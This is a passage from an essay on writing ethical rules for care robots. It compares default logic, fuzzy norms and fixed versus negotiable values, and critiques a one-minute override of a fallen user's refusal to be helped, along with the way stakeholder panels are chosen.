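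John Horty developed this approach with default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. For example, the defaults "call if the user falls" and "do not call if the user refuses" conflict when a user falls and refuses a call. If neither has priority, calling and not calling are equally good ways to follow as many defaults as possible. Horty describes two ways to interpret this. In the first, the robot has both duties and faces a dilemma. In the second, its only duty is to either call or not call, which gives it no guidance. If stakeholders rank the refusal higher, the robot should not call.

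A logic that tolerates conflict does not choose an action for the robot, and an engineer could object that the robot has to do something. But the existing checkers offer even less guidance once a conflict has become unavoidable. They define permitted behaviour as obeying every rule, so they treat breaking one rule as the same failure as breaking all of them. Under a conflict-tolerant logic, a robot that could not avoid wronging the user over the call would still have its other duties, such as staying with her and protecting her privacy.

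The logic also fits the idea that breaking a duty for a good reason can create a new one. For example, if the robot calls for help despite the user's refusal, another rule could require it to tell the user, explain why, and report the decision to a human reviewer. Stakeholders can already write this rule in the SLEEC language. But a defeater cancels the original duty completely, so they would get no reminder from the formal rules that the user might be owed an explanation.

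### Norms that hold by degree

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue that true-or-false logic is too coarse for ethics because conditions such as "dressed" and "highly distressed" come in degrees. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and apply it to the curtain rule.

The user first scores different kinds of clothing by how dressed they make her feel. In their example, tops score 0.4, bottoms 0.5, sleepwear 0.8 and a full dress 1. The robot takes the highest score in each category, adds them up, and treats the user as dressed if the total reaches her threshold of 0.8:

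one sock and a hat: 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, so she is undressed

a T-shirt and trousers: 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so she is dressed

Assadi and Inverardi work out the first line themselves, and the second follows from their scores. More socks make no difference, because only the highest score in a category counts.

If the user is undressed, the decision depends on her distress. The robot estimates this from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A reading can belong partly to two levels, so a fast pulse might be somewhat medium and somewhat high. Each combination of levels has a rule that assigns a distress value of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The final score is a weighted average:

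*D*\* = Σ *w*ᵢ*D*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *D*ᵢ is the distress value that rule *i* assigns, and *w*ᵢ measures how well the readings fit that rule. In the published example, the score is 0.635, which is above the distress threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. If the two examples are combined, the robot opens the curtains on a highly distressed user who is wearing one sock and a hat.

Assadi and Inverardi omit the arithmetic behind 0.635, but the formula allows a rough check. Suppose that none of the low-distress rules apply, and let *h* be the share of the total weight that belongs to the high-distress rules:

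0.5(1 − *h*) + 0.8*h* = 0.635, so *h* = 0.45

More than half of the weight therefore belongs to rules for medium distress. Assadi and Inverardi still classify the user as highly distressed because, they say, the high region dominates above 0.6. Under the same assumption, their formula makes the high-distress rules outweigh the others only above 0.65, and with that threshold the curtains would stay closed.

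The method has an advantage for privacy because the person whose body is on view decides what counts as being dressed, and two users can give different answers. It also distinguishes someone in a dressing gown from someone in a towel.

Assadi and Inverardi go further and claim that their approach addresses the dilemma between privacy and the user's wishes and health. But the curtain rule already resolves that dilemma by letting high distress override privacy. The fuzzy calculation only determines whether the user is distressed enough. Because the score can never exceed 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 would switch the exception off, and privacy would always take priority. Choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore a moral decision, although it looks like a technical setting. In the example, the user chooses the clothing threshold, but the distress threshold comes from the shape of a graph.

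### Fixed and negotiable norms

Another way to handle contested values is to decide in advance which ones people may negotiate. Silva Junior and colleagues do this by treating safety as "hard" ethics and autonomy and privacy as "soft", a distinction they take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

A good argument for some fixed constraints is that they protect patients when a panel is under commercial pressure and might otherwise bargain away almost anything, one reasonable compromise at a time. The other rules can then adapt to different patients and households.

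The difficulty is deciding which values belong in the core. Troquard and colleagues also use the term "soft ethics", but they mean a user's own preferences. They imagine a public office that calls people by number. Ana has turn 3, and Luc, who is blind, has turn 5. Ana has opted to give way to blind people and Luc has asked for priority, so the system calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked, it would have called Ana.

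Both groups treat personal choices as soft, but Ana decides what happens to her turn in the public office, while three specialists decided what would happen to a patient's choice in the Body Sensor Network negotiation.

Floridi uses "soft ethics" for what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. By this definition, a patient's legally protected refusal is not soft, and a design team has no authority to trade it off against other values. A team might therefore do better to sort decisions by who may make them than to sort values into hard and soft. The law would settle some decisions, the panel others, and the patient the rest.

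### Who agreed to the one-minute ban

For example, Calinescu and colleagues resolved the clash between ALMI's fall rule and the smoke alarm by cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one. After that minute, the robot may call even if a responsive user has refused.

The clash with the smoke alarm was probably an easy case. Most people would want a robot to respect refusals and also to report fires, and would agree that a possible fire justifies a call even if the user does not want an ambulance. It is much harder to decide what the robot should do when a user refuses help and there is no fire, and the repair resolves the smoke alarm clash by changing what the robot does in that situation.

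Townsend and colleagues mention a distinction by the epistemologist John Pollock that helps show what went wrong. A rebutting defeater supplies a reason on the other side, while an undercutting defeater removes the support that a reason seemed to give. The repair's other change, which lets the robot call for an unresponsive person, is undercutting. An unconscious person's silence is not a refusal, so the robot overrides nobody by calling. A smoke alarm is a rebutting defeater, because the refusal is real but there is a stronger reason to call. The passing of sixty seconds is neither kind of defeater. If the user might have changed her mind, the robot can ask her again.

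A short ban could still be the right policy, because people sometimes refuse help out of shock or embarrassment, and lying on the floor for a long time is dangerous. But this argument is about falls and gets no support from the smoke alarm, and the team would have to put it to people who are likely to fall.

Each of the four approaches suggests a different repair:

| Approach | A repair that fits it |
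|---|---|
| Specification | A refusal stands unless a smoke alarm is active |
| Tolerating conflict | The robot reports the fire, then tells the user that it went against her refusal and why |
| Degrees | A refusal gives way only when the signs of fire are strong enough |
| Fixed and negotiable norms | The team first decides whether it may limit a capable adult's refusal at all |

None of them leads to a one-minute ban in homes where nothing is burning.

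Calinescu and colleagues write that teams should resolve such defects with the relevant stakeholders. They present the shorter ban as one way to remove the conflict but do not name anyone who agreed to it. Perhaps nobody needed to agree to it, since it is an illustration in a methods paper. A team building a real robot should be able to name a user or an advocate who answered the question "If you fall and tell the robot not to call anyone, may it call after one minute?"

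### Consistent but wrong

A set of rules can be consistent and still be bad. For example, a robot whose only rule is to call for help after every fall, regardless of what the user wants, has no conflicting rules.

The best reply is to use the insufficiency check. For ALMI, stakeholders could list this harm:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
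```

The harm here is a call for help within four minutes of a responsive user's refusal. The result of the check is easy to work out by hand. The original fall rule passes because it forbids any such call, but the repaired rule fails because it lets the robot call at minute 2. If the team had listed this harm before the repair, the check would have shown immediately that the shorter ban allows it.

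This reply works only if somebody considers the call a harm. A panel that unanimously puts safety first could list the same formula as one of the robot's purposes, and the software would then treat the shorter ban as an improvement.

### When the proxy misses the value

Rules can also be consistent and well intended but test for the wrong thing. In Townsend and colleagues' version of one rule, the dressing robot closes the curtains before dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. The floor number is a proxy for whether anyone can see in. It fails if there is a tall building opposite, and the rule doesn't account for people who want the curtains closed whatever floor they live on. The distress score that Assadi and Inverardi propose has a similar weakness. A calm patient with a fever and a racing pulse could score as highly distressed, and the robot would then open the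 curtains while she was undressed.

No consistency check will find these mistakes. Townsend and colleagues can reasonably reply that they aim to capture only some features of a principle, but a reader who sees a rule labelled "privacy" may assume it covers more than it does.

A team can reduce the problem by looking for exceptions to its proxies as well as to its rules. For each proxy, stakeholders can ask when it might be present without the value, and vice versa. With the floor number, they would find the building opposite in the first case, and in the second a ground-floor flat whose windows face a high wall, where open curtains would do no harm. Each answer can become a new measure or a defeater. Some gaps will remain, which is one reason Troquard and colleagues, after showing how to translate SLEEC rules into logic, write that "a comprehensive ethical review of the entire system remains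 essential".

### When the rules run out

In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing wrote that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Townsend et al. and Calinescu et al. both quote him. Furlan defends the philosophical version of Turing's claim, the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite or reasonably detailed list can include all the exceptions to a moral principle.

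According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, many people who work in bioethics are highly sceptical of applying a grand moral theory directly to practical problems. Some prefer casuistry, or reasoning from particular cases, and others prefer principles of middling generality. A casuist might object to SLEEC rules because a rule fixes which facts matter before the case arises.

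There are many possible cases even when everyone knows the relevant facts. If each of the dressing robot's 42 measures were only a yes or no, there would still be 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, combinations. A solver can search these without listing them all, but it can't account for a fact for which nobody has defined a measure. Townsend and colleagues point out that if the lights are off at night, the robot could open the curtains without exposing an undressed user. A rule set with no measure for the lighting cannot include that exception.

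The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are more optimistic about principles. They think a principle can refer to all its relevant known defeaters together, without listing each one. A person can follow an instruction such as "open the curtains unless there is a good reason not to". But a robot has no sensor that can detect good reasons, so stakeholders have to name each defeater in SLEEC rules.

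Explicit defeaters are still a strong reply to Turing, because the rules don't have to be complete to be useful. A team can add an exception when it discovers one, then rerun the checks. Horty doubts that anyone could write, or learn, a rule with every exception built in. Townsend and colleagues conclude that a team needs a stopping point, but their criterion depends on the participants' confidence, and a group with similar backgrounds may become confident too early. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria among the unsolved problems.

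Until they do, a team can at least decide what happens in cases the rules do not cover. For example, the robot could contact a person whenever it detects a situation its designers did not test. That person could judge the case as a human carer would, although the robot will not always recognise that a situation is new.

### Who was in the room

Agreement among stakeholders also depends on who the stakeholders are. Suppose five specialists each say for how many minutes a robot should respect a refusal, and the team adopts the middle answer (the numbers are invented):

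1, 1, **2**, 5, 5

The team then invites two patients, who both say 30 minutes:

1, 1, 2, **5**, 5, 30, 30

The answer rises from two minutes to five, although no specialist has changed their mind. Both panels followed a fair procedure and could truthfully say they had reached a decision. A conflict checker would treat the two numbers as equally legitimate inputs.

Townsend and colleagues reply that discussion gives the rules legitimacy, even when it does not resolve the conflict. They warn that discussion can reveal deeper disagreement than expected. They also doubt that handing a hard moral question to a machine would settle it, because people would then argue about whether the machine's answer was legitimate. When a disagreement cannot be resolved, they suggest that the group acknowledge this and agree on a policy for proceeding. People who disagree with a rule may still accept it if they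 had a fair chance to argue against it, but patients who were not invited to the discussion do not have that reason to accept it.

Calinescu and colleagues allow that cancelling the project may be the right response to some disagreements. This possibility gives people who object some bargaining power, because the team cannot assume that some version of the robot will go ahead. But if the project is cancelled, a person who would have welcomed the robot's help could lie on the floor all night because a panel could not agree about people who would refuse it.

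Teams that cannot agree on one of a robot's functions can sometimes remove it and deploy the rest. If ALMI's stakeholders could not agree on when the robot may override a refusal, they could remove its ability to call for help after a fall and keep the cooking assistance. The user would have to know before relying on the robot that it will not call for help, and would need another way to get help, such as a pendant alarm that she presses herself.
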